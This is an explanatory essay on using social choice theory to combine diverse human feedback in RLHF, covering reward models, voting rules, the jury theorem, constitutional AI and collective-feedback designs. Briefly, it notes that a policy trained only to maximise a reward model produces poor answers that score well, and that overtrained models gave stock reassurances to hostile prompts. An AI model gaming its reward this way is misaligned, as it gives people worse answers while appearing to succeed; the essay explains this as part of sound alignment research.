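# The Case for Using Social Choice Theory to Align AI with Diverse Human Feedback

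## Training on human judgments and the theory of voting

The case for using social choice theory in AI alignment is that developers who train an AI model on many people's judgments are making a collective decision, and that the theory of voting should guide how they make it. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into a joint result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made this case in a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which drew on a Berkeley workshop held in December 2023.

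### From comparisons to a trained model

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers first fine-tune such a model on sample dialogues so that it replies like an assistant. They then have to teach it which replies are better, but nobody can write a formula for that. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this.

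The modern form of the method dates to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people watched pairs of short clips of an AI agent and picked the one they preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. Lambert, who also co-wrote the position paper, treats their procedure as the standard one.

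First, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person who judges AI outputs for training) ranks them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the training set covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

A training algorithm cannot maximise a pile of comparisons. It needs a number for each answer, the reward. Developers get from comparisons to numbers by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ on prompt x depends only on the difference between their rewards:

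$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Two answers with equal rewards split raters evenly. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so only the differences between rewards are meaningful.

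Developers then look for the rewards that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. For a comparison in which a rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the logistic loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the current reward for the preferred answer is 2 points higher than the other answer's, the loss is about 0.13. If it is 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training closes the gap and then moves the preferred answer ahead. When there are only two answers and 70% of raters prefer one, the best fit makes that answer's reward 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is 0.70.

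The reward model that produces these scores is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to train models of up to 175 billion. The reward model is meant to score answers that no rater has seen, since the model being trained will produce thousands of new ones.

In the last step the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Researchers call the model at this point a policy, written π, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The objective is

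$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward. The right-hand term penalizes drift from the starting model, π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages, over the new policy's own answers, the logarithm of the ratio of their new to old probabilities. It is included because the reward model only approximates what raters want, so a policy trained only to maximize the reward will produce poor answers that score well.

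The smaller β is, the more strongly the trained policy favours high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) recall in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward, e^(r/β) in the notation above, and then rescales. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With β at 1, the trained model produces the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who would prefer it. With β at 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost always produces an answer that only 73% of raters would prefer.

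RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, they reward correct answers directly. Lambert associates human preferences mainly with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. That leaves RLHF with many of the questions on which raters can reasonably disagree, because no program can check the answers.

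### Written principles in place of raters

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more, while a comparison by an AI model costs less than a cent. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method of the same name, developed at Anthropic, in which a language model makes many of the comparisons using a written list of principles called the constitution.

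Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They instructed it to criticise each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it, repeated this several times, and fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. That model then produced pairs of answers, and a separate feedback model judged which of each pair was less harmful, again under a randomly chosen principle. One of the 16 principles for this step was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model fitted to 182,831 of these machine comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The drift penalty was still needed. Models trained for too long began to answer hostile prompts with "you are valid, valued,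 and cared for".

Anthropic still uses constitutional AI and has since revised its constitution. The method sets out the standard of judgment in a document short enough to read, unlike tens of thousands of private labels. But someone still has to write the principles, and people who disagree about answers will probably disagree about principles too. Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc for research, and thought a wider set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

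### The vocabulary of voting

In *Social Choice Theory*, the philosopher Christian List describes the field as a cluster of models and results about combining individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgments, into collective outputs. In the version most relevant here, each voter ranks a set of alternatives. The list of all the voters' rankings is called a preference profile. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective ranking, a score for each alternative, a winner or a lottery over the alternatives.

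Theorists compare rules by proving which axioms each one satisfies. An axiom is a property that a rule must have on every possible profile. Unanimity, for example, requires the collective result to rank A above B whenever every voter prefers A to B. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that axioms can be incompatible even when each looks harmless on its own.

For two alternatives, majority vote is the obvious rule. For three or more, one can hold a majority vote on each pair, and an alternative that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French theorist. There may be no such winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern called a majority cycle, even though no single voter's ranking is cyclic.

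Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example that has 23 voters and three alternatives, A, B and C. The voters can represent raters, and the alternatives can represent three answers to one prompt.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

**Borda count** gives an alternative 2 points for each voter who ranks it first, 1 for each who ranks it second and 0 for each who ranks it last.

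- A has 8 first places and 4 second places: 16 + 4 = 20 points.
- B has 9 first places and 6 second places: 18 + 6 = 24 points.
- C has 6 first places and 13 second places: 12 + 13 = 25 points.

The collective ranking is C, B, A. Adding up how often voters prefer an alternative to each of the others gives the same scores, as shown in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*. For C, 15 voters prefer it to A and 10 prefer it to B, which again gives 25. This method needs only pairwise comparisons, the kind of data that RLHF collects. Halpern and colleagues show that under idealised conditions a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers exactly as Borda count does.

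**Instant runoff** eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. A has 8 first-place votes, B has 9 and C has 6, so it eliminates C first. Four of C's supporters rank A next and two rank B next, so A beats B by 12 to 11. The ranking is A, B, C.

**Ranked pairs** works from the majority contests, taking the largest margins first. Here they are:

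- C beats A by 15 to 8, a margin of 7.
- B beats C by 13 to 10, a margin of 3.
- A beats B by 12 to 11, a margin of 1.

These three results form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. The rule accepts C over A, then B over C. Accepting A over B, the narrowest result, would complete the cycle, so the rule drops it. The ranking is B, C, A.

Each of the three alternatives wins under a different rule, on identical ballots. Majority preferences can't show which rule is correct, because every possible winner loses to another alternative in a head-to-head vote. B beats C with 13 votes, C beats A with 15, and A beats B with 12. The example is close and was built to make the rules diverge, and many profiles would give the same winner under all three. But a training procedure has to return a result for close profiles too. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so its ranking can't form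 a cycle, and a model fitted to these 23 raters would have to go against at least one of the three majorities.

### Error or conflict

Whether such a profile calls for a voting rule depends on why the raters disagree. One possibility is that each prompt has a true ranking of answers, and raters sometimes get it wrong because they are tired, misread, or click the wrong button. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the Bradley-Terry model this way, as an account of how a noisy or unreliable labeler chooses between answers. Conitzer and colleagues likewise describe RLHF as assuming that human preferences reflect a true reward function, apart from noise. If so, the minority in a 70–30 split made mistakes, and the remedy is more data or more careful raters.

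On the other reading, the 70% and the 30% want different things, and each rater would give the same answer if asked again. Collecting more data will then measure the split more exactly but won't settle it. Somebody has to decide whether the model should follow the larger group, give a compromise answer that few people love, or sometimes give one group's answer and sometimes the other's.

Under the logistic loss, a population in which every rater prefers y with probability 0.7 produces the same reward gap, 0.85, as one in which 70% of raters always prefer y, because the expected comparisons on that pair are the same. Asking the same people the same question repeatedly would help to distinguish the two populations, but developers have not usually collected data this way. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled just once, by one of its team of about 40 labellers.

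Ouyang and colleagues' measurements fit a mixture of the two. Their training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of raters predicted those groups' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and a fifth group's with 69.6%, so the groups shared many preferences. But the raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had selected them partly for their agreement with its own researchers. A second group, hired through the same vendors without the screening test, agreed among themselves even more often, at 77.3%. Screening therefore cannot fully explain the agreement, though neither group provides much evidence of how far a broader public would agree.

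Voting theory can help whether raters are treated as interchangeable measuring instruments or as parties to a conflict. Conitzer and colleagues point to a long literature on voting as a way to get facts right, in which many fallible judges do better together than alone. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might want to give more weight to raters who belong to it. If raters are measuring instruments, the only reason to do this is that those raters measure more accurately, but if they are parties to a conflict, the developer is deciding how many votes each of them gets.

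## The argument of the position papers

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make such decisions deliberately, with the help of a theory built for them. Their argument has four premises:

1. The people whose judgments train an AI model disagree, often for reasons other than error.
2. Training produces one model from all their judgments, so it combines them by some rule, even if the developer never chose one.
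3. A rule that nobody has examined can leave groups of people out.
4. Social choice theorists have studied such rules since the 1950s and know many of the ways they fail.

They conclude that developers should draw on social choice theory in deciding who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it.

People's judgments need to be combined only because many people share one model. Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate systems instead, for example by letting each country train one on its own citizens' feedback. But a body like the US federal government may want one system for the whole country, and separate systems with competing goals might come into conflict. Fitting a model to each user would avoid the need to combine judgments, but Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Personalization also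 wouldn't settle how a model should answer a user whose request affects someone else.

Combining feedback can leave groups out. Suppose 30% of raters share an outlook and lose to the other 70% on each of 1,000 contested prompts. A model that always gives the higher-scoring answer will never give the answer the 30% prefer. Majority vote, one of the most thoroughly studied rules, would do the same. This risk is therefore a reason to examine a rule before using it, but it does not favour any particular rule. Some rules are meant to represent minorities. Multiwinner rules, for instance, pick a small set of options that reflects the range of voters' preferences, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could list the winning answers as bullet points in a single reply.

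They give an example, with three raters, of the kind of mistake that theorists already know about. All three raters agree that a model should give an answer if and only if it is both safe and helpful.

| | Is the answer safe? | Is it helpful? | Should the model give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

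Each rater is consistent, but one majority finds the answer safe, another finds it helpful, and a third votes against giving it. A developer who collects separate labels for safety, helpfulness and overall quality could run into this without noticing. One remedy the authors mention is to consider only consistent sets of judgments and pick the set closest to what the raters reported. If distance means the number of judgments that differ, the three raters' own sets tie for closest, each with a total distance of 4 from the three reports. Another remedy is to have the raters vote only on safety and helpfulness and to infer from the results whether the model should give the answer, which here means it does. If the raters vote only on whether to give the answer, the model withholds it. All these procedures can produce consistent results, but the choice between them depends partly on how bad it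 would be to release an unsafe answer.

### Decisions that come before the vote

Baum, an earlier critic, thought that choices like this one undercut the whole approach. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argued that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to find. Designers must first make decisions about what Baum calls standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). A vote can't make these decisions from scratch, because somebody must decide who votes. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

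Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns from its occupants. They would like to arrive sooner, while nearly everyone else would benefit from lower energy use. One study he cites found that programming alone could change energy efficiency per mile by 13%. If the car learns only from its occupants, nobody else has standing. Similar questions arise about children, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and about future generations, who can't answer surveys. Baum concludes that these questions can matter more than whether to use social choice.

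Conitzer and colleagues include all three of Baum's decisions in their research agenda. They suggest that representatives could speak for small children and animals. For choosing raters, they point to methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, statistical sampling, elected representatives, and systems in which people delegate their votes. These methods help a developer find a small group to represent a large population, but the developer still has to choose the population. For a chatbot with users around the world, it could be the paying customers, all the users, or everyone its answers affect.

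Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik raise a related objection in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that combining people's opinions can't replace weighing moral considerations against each other, and only moves that work elsewhere, often where it is harder to see. The safety example supports them, since a developer who picks a voting procedure there is also deciding how cautious the model will be. But a developer who has never heard of voting theory makes the same decision and is less likely to realise it.

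### The expected benefits

Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled approach to bring three benefits. The system would probably be fairer, because it would consider a broader group of people. Feedback on questions of truthfulness would generally be more accurate. More people would probably support the result, though they give no separate evidence for this last prediction.

The fairness that the position papers describe comes mostly from who is recruited. A developer could include a broader group just by hiring raters in every country and averaging their scores. Even the best voting rule, if applied to 40 contractors, represents only those contractors. Voting theory has more to add once the group is broader and its members disagree.

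The authors also concede that combining conflicting feedback is complex, that the effects of using social choice for it need much more research, and that legal and political questions need work from other fields. They are unsure what to do about raters' psychological biases. To correct for a bias, a developer has to assume that the rater has "true" values behind the answers, and the authors ask whether such values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether someone could abuse these corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

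### When a majority gets the facts right

Of the three benefits, accuracy is the easiest to test, because there is a theorem about it. Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem in 1785. Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, sets out the conditions. A statement is either true or false. Each voter judges it correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The voters' judgments are statistically independent, and they report them honestly. Under these conditions the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. For an odd number of voters n, it is

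$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Take five raters who are each right 70% of the time. Exactly three of them are right in 30.9% of cases, four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The same formula gives the other figures here:

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
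| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

When raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Raters who guess between true and false are right half the time, so something has to mislead them for them to do worse. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, mention two biases that could mislead raters, a preference for long answers and a preference for sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree with whatever the user says. If the false answer in a pair is longer and more agreeable, most raters may choose it. It is reasonable to assume that raters are right more than half the time about facts they know or can look up, such as the capital of a country, but this is much less safe to assume for specialised claims they can't check, such as whether two drugs interact.

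Raters' independence depends partly on their working conditions. According to Prasad, Condorcet wanted citizens to vote by mail instead of in large meetings, so that they would be less likely to form factions and stop thinking independently. Raters who label answers alone at their own computers work in similar conditions. But people who never meet can still make the same mistakes because they have read the same websites, follow the same instructions or have similar backgrounds. OpenAI's practice of selecting raters partly for their agreement with its researchers could make shared mistakes more likely.

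Shared mistakes limit how accurate a crowd can be. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, where a common misconception misleads them. Their average accuracy is 70%. A majority of five gets 94.2% of the ordinary questions right and 16.3% of the misleading ones, or 78.6% overall, compared with 83.7% if their errors were independent. With thousands of raters, overall accuracy approaches 80% but cannot exceed it, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong on every misleading question. Weaker correlations do less harm, since errors that each rater shares with only a few others still tend to cancel out in a large group. Conitzer and colleagues support their accuracy claim with work by the economist Marcus Pivato on correlated voters, so they are not relying on strict independence.

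High agreement doesn't prove that raters are competent. Two independent raters who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1−p)². If every one of OpenAI's comparisons had a correct answer, the 72.6% agreement between its raters would fit raters who are right 83.6% of the time and raters who are right 16.4% of the time equally well. A developer can tell which kind it has only by checking some answers against a source outside the group.

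The theorem also is about several people judging the same question, but OpenAI paid for only one label on most comparisons. A developer who can afford 10,000 judgments could have one person judge each of 10,000 comparisons, or five people judge each of 2,000. The five-person majorities would be more reliable, but the reward model would learn from fewer examples. Since the reward model already pools information from similar comparisons, it is not obvious which would produce better scores.

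Weighting votes can be more accurate than counting them equally when some raters are better judges than others. For independent raters and a statement that is equally likely to be true or false, the best rule gives each vote a weight of log(p/(1−p)), where p is the rater's probability of being right. A specialist who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the specialist outvotes five such raters but not six. Conitzer and colleagues mention weighted voting as an option but point out that it violates anonymity, the democratic principle that swapping two voters' ballots should not change the result. They leave open whether this principle should apply to AI development. If it should, a developer may have to give up some accuracy for fairness.

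### From facts to morals

Some earlier writers hoped that crowds could improve moral judgments too. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) wanted to avoid writing ad hoc moral rules for every application, such as kidney exchanges, in which algorithms decide which patients receive which organs. They suggested, among other things, learning models of several people's moral values and having the models vote. They thought the result might be morally better than any one person's judgment because individual mistakes would cancel out. Similarly, Prasad interprets Condorcet as holding that one person can verify a moral claim only with low probability, but that many people together might, under the right conditions, do so with relatively high probability.

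The mathematics would apply to moral claims if they were true or false and people were right about them more often than not. But it is hard to know whether people are right that often. If a large majority accepted slavery, the result would be wrong but held with high confidence, and there is no agreed set of correct answers that would expose the error. Baum adds that anyone who says a crowd reaches better ethical views needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. Yet a main reason for consulting a crowd is that it seems unfair for developers to impose their own standard.

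This objection does not apply to the 2024 position paper, because the paper claims greater accuracy only on questions of truthfulness. But this limit means the jury theorem does not help with many of the comparisons on which raters disagree most, such as how blunt an answer should be or how much risk is acceptable.

### Axioms and welfare

For comparisons like these, developers need another way to tell a good rule from a bad one. The traditional way is to use axioms, which Conitzer and colleagues discuss at length. Dai and Fleisig, writing at the same time, regard axioms as only one of several useful approaches. They give at least as much importance to distortion, which measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it uses only people's votes and not how much the outcome matters to them.

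Suppose 51 raters value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while 49 raters value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 51 to 49 but gives the raters an average value of 0.31, whereas B would have given them 0.75. Unanimity does not apply here because the raters disagree, but the welfare loss is large. Distortion is the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare the rule delivers, in the worst case that the votes allow. Dai and Fleisig give an example closer to AI training. A rater may prefer longer answers and answers free of gendered stereotypes, but care far more about the model learning to avoid stereotypes.

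Dai and Fleisig also warn against applying theorems about elections directly to reward models. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. Some axioms must be carefully reformulated to make sense in this setting, and others, such as the requirement that a rule never produce a tie, have no clear equivalent. They also complain that researchers on RLHF have worked almost exclusively on predicting preferences about new answers and have neglected how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

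They also don't expect one rule to suit every question. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions might call for majority rule. A model could adapt to each user when explaining a mathematics problem, since the best explanation is partly a matter of taste, but how it discusses a conspiracy theory may require a single judgment that applies to everyone.

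*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work that uses machine learning to design collective decision procedures, lists further weaknesses of the axiomatic approach. Many desirable axioms are incompatible, and the procedures often assume more rationality than people show. The guarantees also typically concern the worst case, regardless of what real data look like. Theorists therefore classify a rule that violates an axiom on one contrived profile in a million with a rule that violates it half the time. Dai and Fleisig mention newer methods that distinguish rules that often satisfy an axiom from those that rarely do.

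### The workshops

The 2024 position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023, the first in a series called Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI). The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and the philosopher Wesley Holliday organised it. Its list of 27 participants includes nine of the paper's twelve authors. Prasad and Pivato took part, as did machine learning researchers such as Nathan Lambert and Anca Dragan. So did Saffron Huang, who worked on a project to write an AI constitution with public input.

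Later meetings took place alongside AI conferences. The second, in Santiago de Compostela on 19–20 October 2024, had about 40 registered participants (Heitzig 2024, *Save the date 19+20 October*). Its call for contributions covered learning from collective human feedback and democratic input to AI. It also listed subjects that the position paper does not discuss, such as corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction by people. Eric Pacuit, another of the position paper's authors, joined the organisers for the SC4AI meeting in Detroit in May 2025. The original three organised the one in Paris on 26 February 2026.

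The calls for Detroit and Paris largely repeated the earlier list of topics, but the research had become more specific. Most of the 2024 position paper consists of questions, such as who should provide feedback and which concepts from voting theory are relevant. The Paris programme included talks on quantitative relaxations of Arrow's axioms, on making reward training satisfy axioms, and on using social choice when a model answers a user. Interest had also spread beyond the series. At the *Bellairs Workshop on Social Choice and Learning* (2026), held in May, Sonja Kraiczy was due to speak on enforcing axioms, and Paul Gölz, who had been in Berkeley, was due to speak on the distortion of AI alignment.

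### The claim in 2026

In their survey of June 2026, Halpern and colleagues make a more technical case for social choice. They credit the field with identifying the aggregation rules implicit in standard training methods, using axioms to prove that these rules fail under certain conditions, and drawing on a large stock of other rules to design new methods. They do not list greater accuracy or broader buy-in among these contributions. A developer can check each contribution by reading a proof or testing a method, without predicting how the public will react.

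Halpern and colleagues also say more than the 2024 paper did about where the comparison with voting fails. A reward model has to generalise from the answers raters saw to new answers, from selected prompts to the prompts users write, and from a sample of raters to a much larger population. The policy is what matters in the end, since users never see the reward model. Even if a reward model combines raters' preferences exactly as an axiom requires, the policy trained on it may not.

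## Where a voting rule would enter training

A developer who wants to choose the aggregation rule openly has to decide where in training to apply it. Conitzer and colleagues sketch designs that apply it to rankings from real raters, to ratings that a model predicts, or to a simulated vote between answers. They call the designs that keep the reinforcement learning step "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback" (RLCHF).

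### Combining a jury's rankings

In ordinary RLHF, one rater's ranking of the answers to a prompt usually goes straight into the reward model's training data. The simplest form of RLCHF replaces that rater with a jury. Each juror ranks the same answers, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. If the 23 voters in the earlier example were a jury, the voting rule would determine which of the three answers the reward model learned to rank first.

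The cost in labels grows with the jury. For OpenAI's 33,000 prompts, juries of five would have had to produce about 165,000 rankings.

The rule works on real rankings, so prediction error arises only later, when the reward model scores answers that no jury saw. But small juries can misrepresent the population. If 60% of people prefer A to B, nearly a third of random five-person juries will have a majority for B.

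A collective ranking also does not record the size of the majority, since a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. Suppose 60% of people prefer one style of answer across many similar prompts. Labels from individuals lead to a reward gap of 0.41 between the styles. Juries of five favour the majority's style 68.3% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.77, and juries of 25 raise it to 1.70, even though people's opinions are the same in each case. With β at 1 and a starting model that uses both styles equally, the trained model would use the majority's style 60% of the time with individual labels, 68% with juries of five and 85% with juries of 25.

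### Combining predicted ratings

The other form of RLCHF needs a model of individual preferences, ψ. Its inputs are a prompt x, an answer y and a list f of a rater's features, such as age or country, and its output is the rating that such a person would give. The developer draws up N lists of features that represent the people the system will affect, predicts all their ratings and combines them with a welfare function W:

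$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\dots,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

This number then serves as the reward. Suppose three simulated people rate one answer 9, 9 and 2, and another answer 6, 6 and 6. If W is the average, the first answer wins by 6.7 to 6. If W is the minimum, which protects whoever is worst off, the second wins by 6 to 2.

This design needs a record of the raters' features and enough labels from each kind of person, but it doesn't need several people to judge each prompt. Simulating people takes only computation, so a group that supplied 2% of the labels can still have 10% of the votes if it makes up 10% of the population. However, the model will probably predict that group's ratings less accurately.

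Here, prediction errors arise before the voting rule is applied. If half the people with a given set of features would rate an answer 10 and the other half 0, a model that predicts their average gives all of them a 5, which removes their disagreement from the rule's input. Prediction error also affects welfare functions differently. If 100 people would all rate an answer 6, and each prediction is randomly one point too high or too low, the average stays close to 6 but the minimum is almost certainly 5.

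### Simulating the vote

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest dropping the reinforcement learning step. The simulated people vote on the candidate answers to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes the language model to imitate the winners. In a more radical version, the vote happens each time a user sends a prompt. The language model writes several candidates, the simulated people rate them, and the user receives the winner.

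Both versions need the same labels as the previous design. Voting at answer time also takes computation for every question. With 16 candidate answers and 100 simulated people, the system must predict 1,600 ratings. In return, users get the actual winner under the rule, whereas a model that imitates past winners has to generalise to new prompts. The developer can also change the rule without retraining.

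Prediction errors matter in a simulated vote only if they change the winner. *Generative AI voting* simulated voters with language models, using data from US elections and a Swiss city's participatory budget. It concluded that fair collective choices are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies.

Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences*, had already built a system close to the answer-time version. A language model wrote candidate statements for a group, a reward model predicted how much each member would approve of them, and a welfare function ranked the statements. More than 70% of the time, people preferred the system's statements to those from models that had only been prompted. The system also clearly outperformed a fine-tuned model without the ranking step. Members whom the researchers secretly left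 out of the calculation were more likely to dissent, so the statements depended on whose views the system counted.

### Choosing the voters

All these designs depend on who the raters are. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested how much this matters using PRISM, a public dataset that records its raters' demographics. They used an algorithm that selects citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 raters matching US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. They trained one Llama model on the panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters. GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers against 75 principles from a public consultation of about 1,000 Americans. At 8 billion parameters, the panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time.

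Representativeness may not explain this result. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater by their chance of being selected for a panel. Averaged over many possible panels, this weighted objective is identical to the objective for training on a panel, yet the weighted model beat the unweighted full-pool model only 52.0% of the time. The panel may have been a lucky draw, or repeated training on a small dataset may have helped. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members belonged to PRISM's US group.

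Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, asks how many labels a sample needs. Qiu treats each label as one random person's view on one random issue, and scores a policy by how often it matches such views. For yes-or-no issues, on the order of V/ε² labels are enough to estimate this score to within ε for every policy the model could learn, where V measures how flexible the model is. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many labels, but the size of the population makes no difference. The guarantee covers only average agreement, so it does not protect a minority that loses on every issue.

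### Choosing the ballot

Conitzer and colleagues want feedback to be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Written comments are natural and informative but hard to train on. Asking raters to sort answers alphabetically is easy and produces usable data, but doesn't reveal their preferences. They suggest letting raters choose between formats such as approval votes, rankings, ratings like "between 7 and 9" and free text, which a language model would convert into numbers. This would make taking part easier, but the conversion could introduce errors.

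The type of feedback people give also limits which voting rules can be used. Borda count and ranked pairs need only comparisons, while averaging needs ratings. An average rating is hard to interpret unless one person's 7 means about the same as another's.

Many major open-source RLHF projects gather graded judgments, reduce them to two or three levels and then in effect average them, according to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025). In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of using fewer levels. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Training on five-point ratings lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The yes-or-no version also left out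 neutral ratings, so some of the difference may come from having less data.

### Principles as voters

Principles can, in effect, serve as the voters in place of people. Conitzer and colleagues describe a system in which raters justify their rankings by saying how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system learns to rate answers on each principle separately and to combine those ratings. People could choose the list in an earlier vote.

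Constitutional AI comes close to giving principles equal votes, because Bai and colleagues drew one at random for each comparison. With 16 principles, each is applied to about a sixteenth of the comparisons. Equal votes are harder to defend for principles than for people, since a rule against helping with violence seems to deserve more weight than one about politeness. The drafter can also change the outcome by splitting one principle into three, which gives it three votes. Learning the weights from raters' rankings avoids this, but the developer must again combine the judgments of raters who disagree, this time about which principles matter most.

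### Systems with a replaceable rule

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), by a co-author of the position paper, describes a pipeline for voting on candidate answers at answer time, in which the developer can change the voting rule. It represents each rater's reward model as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. Learning these functions takes a large dataset, but after that a new rater needs only a handful of weights, which earlier work estimated from as few as ten comparisons. A jury of these personal reward models ranks the candidate answers, and a standard software library applies the chosen rule.

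The jury can also change as people's values do. Freedman proposes recruiting new raters in each period and dropping the oldest. The jury's values then differ from the current population's by at most the sum of three errors, from estimating jurors' weights, sampling too few jurors and using old jurors. If values shift by at most δ per period and the jury covers ω periods, the error from using old jurors is at most (ω−1)δ/2. Keeping jurors for longer makes the jury larger but more out of date.

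*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that picks a set of viewpoints for a chatbot to draw on. Each of n simulated people gets a budget of 1, and each of the k places in the set costs n/k. The rule gradually lowers the rating that counts as approval until the supporters of some viewpoint can together afford a place for it, then charges them for that place. With 100 people and ten places, a place costs 10, so a group of 30 with similar views can afford three.

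They prove that a random sample can stand in for a huge population. The number of simulated people needed is

$$n = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2k\,n_H}{\delta}$$

where n_H is the population, δ is now the chance of failure and ε is how far a group must exceed its proportional share before the guarantee applies. For ten places, a 5% chance of failure and ε of 4 percentage points, the formula gives about 6,200 simulated people for a population of one million and 9,000 for eight billion. The guarantee is approximate even when the simulations are perfect.

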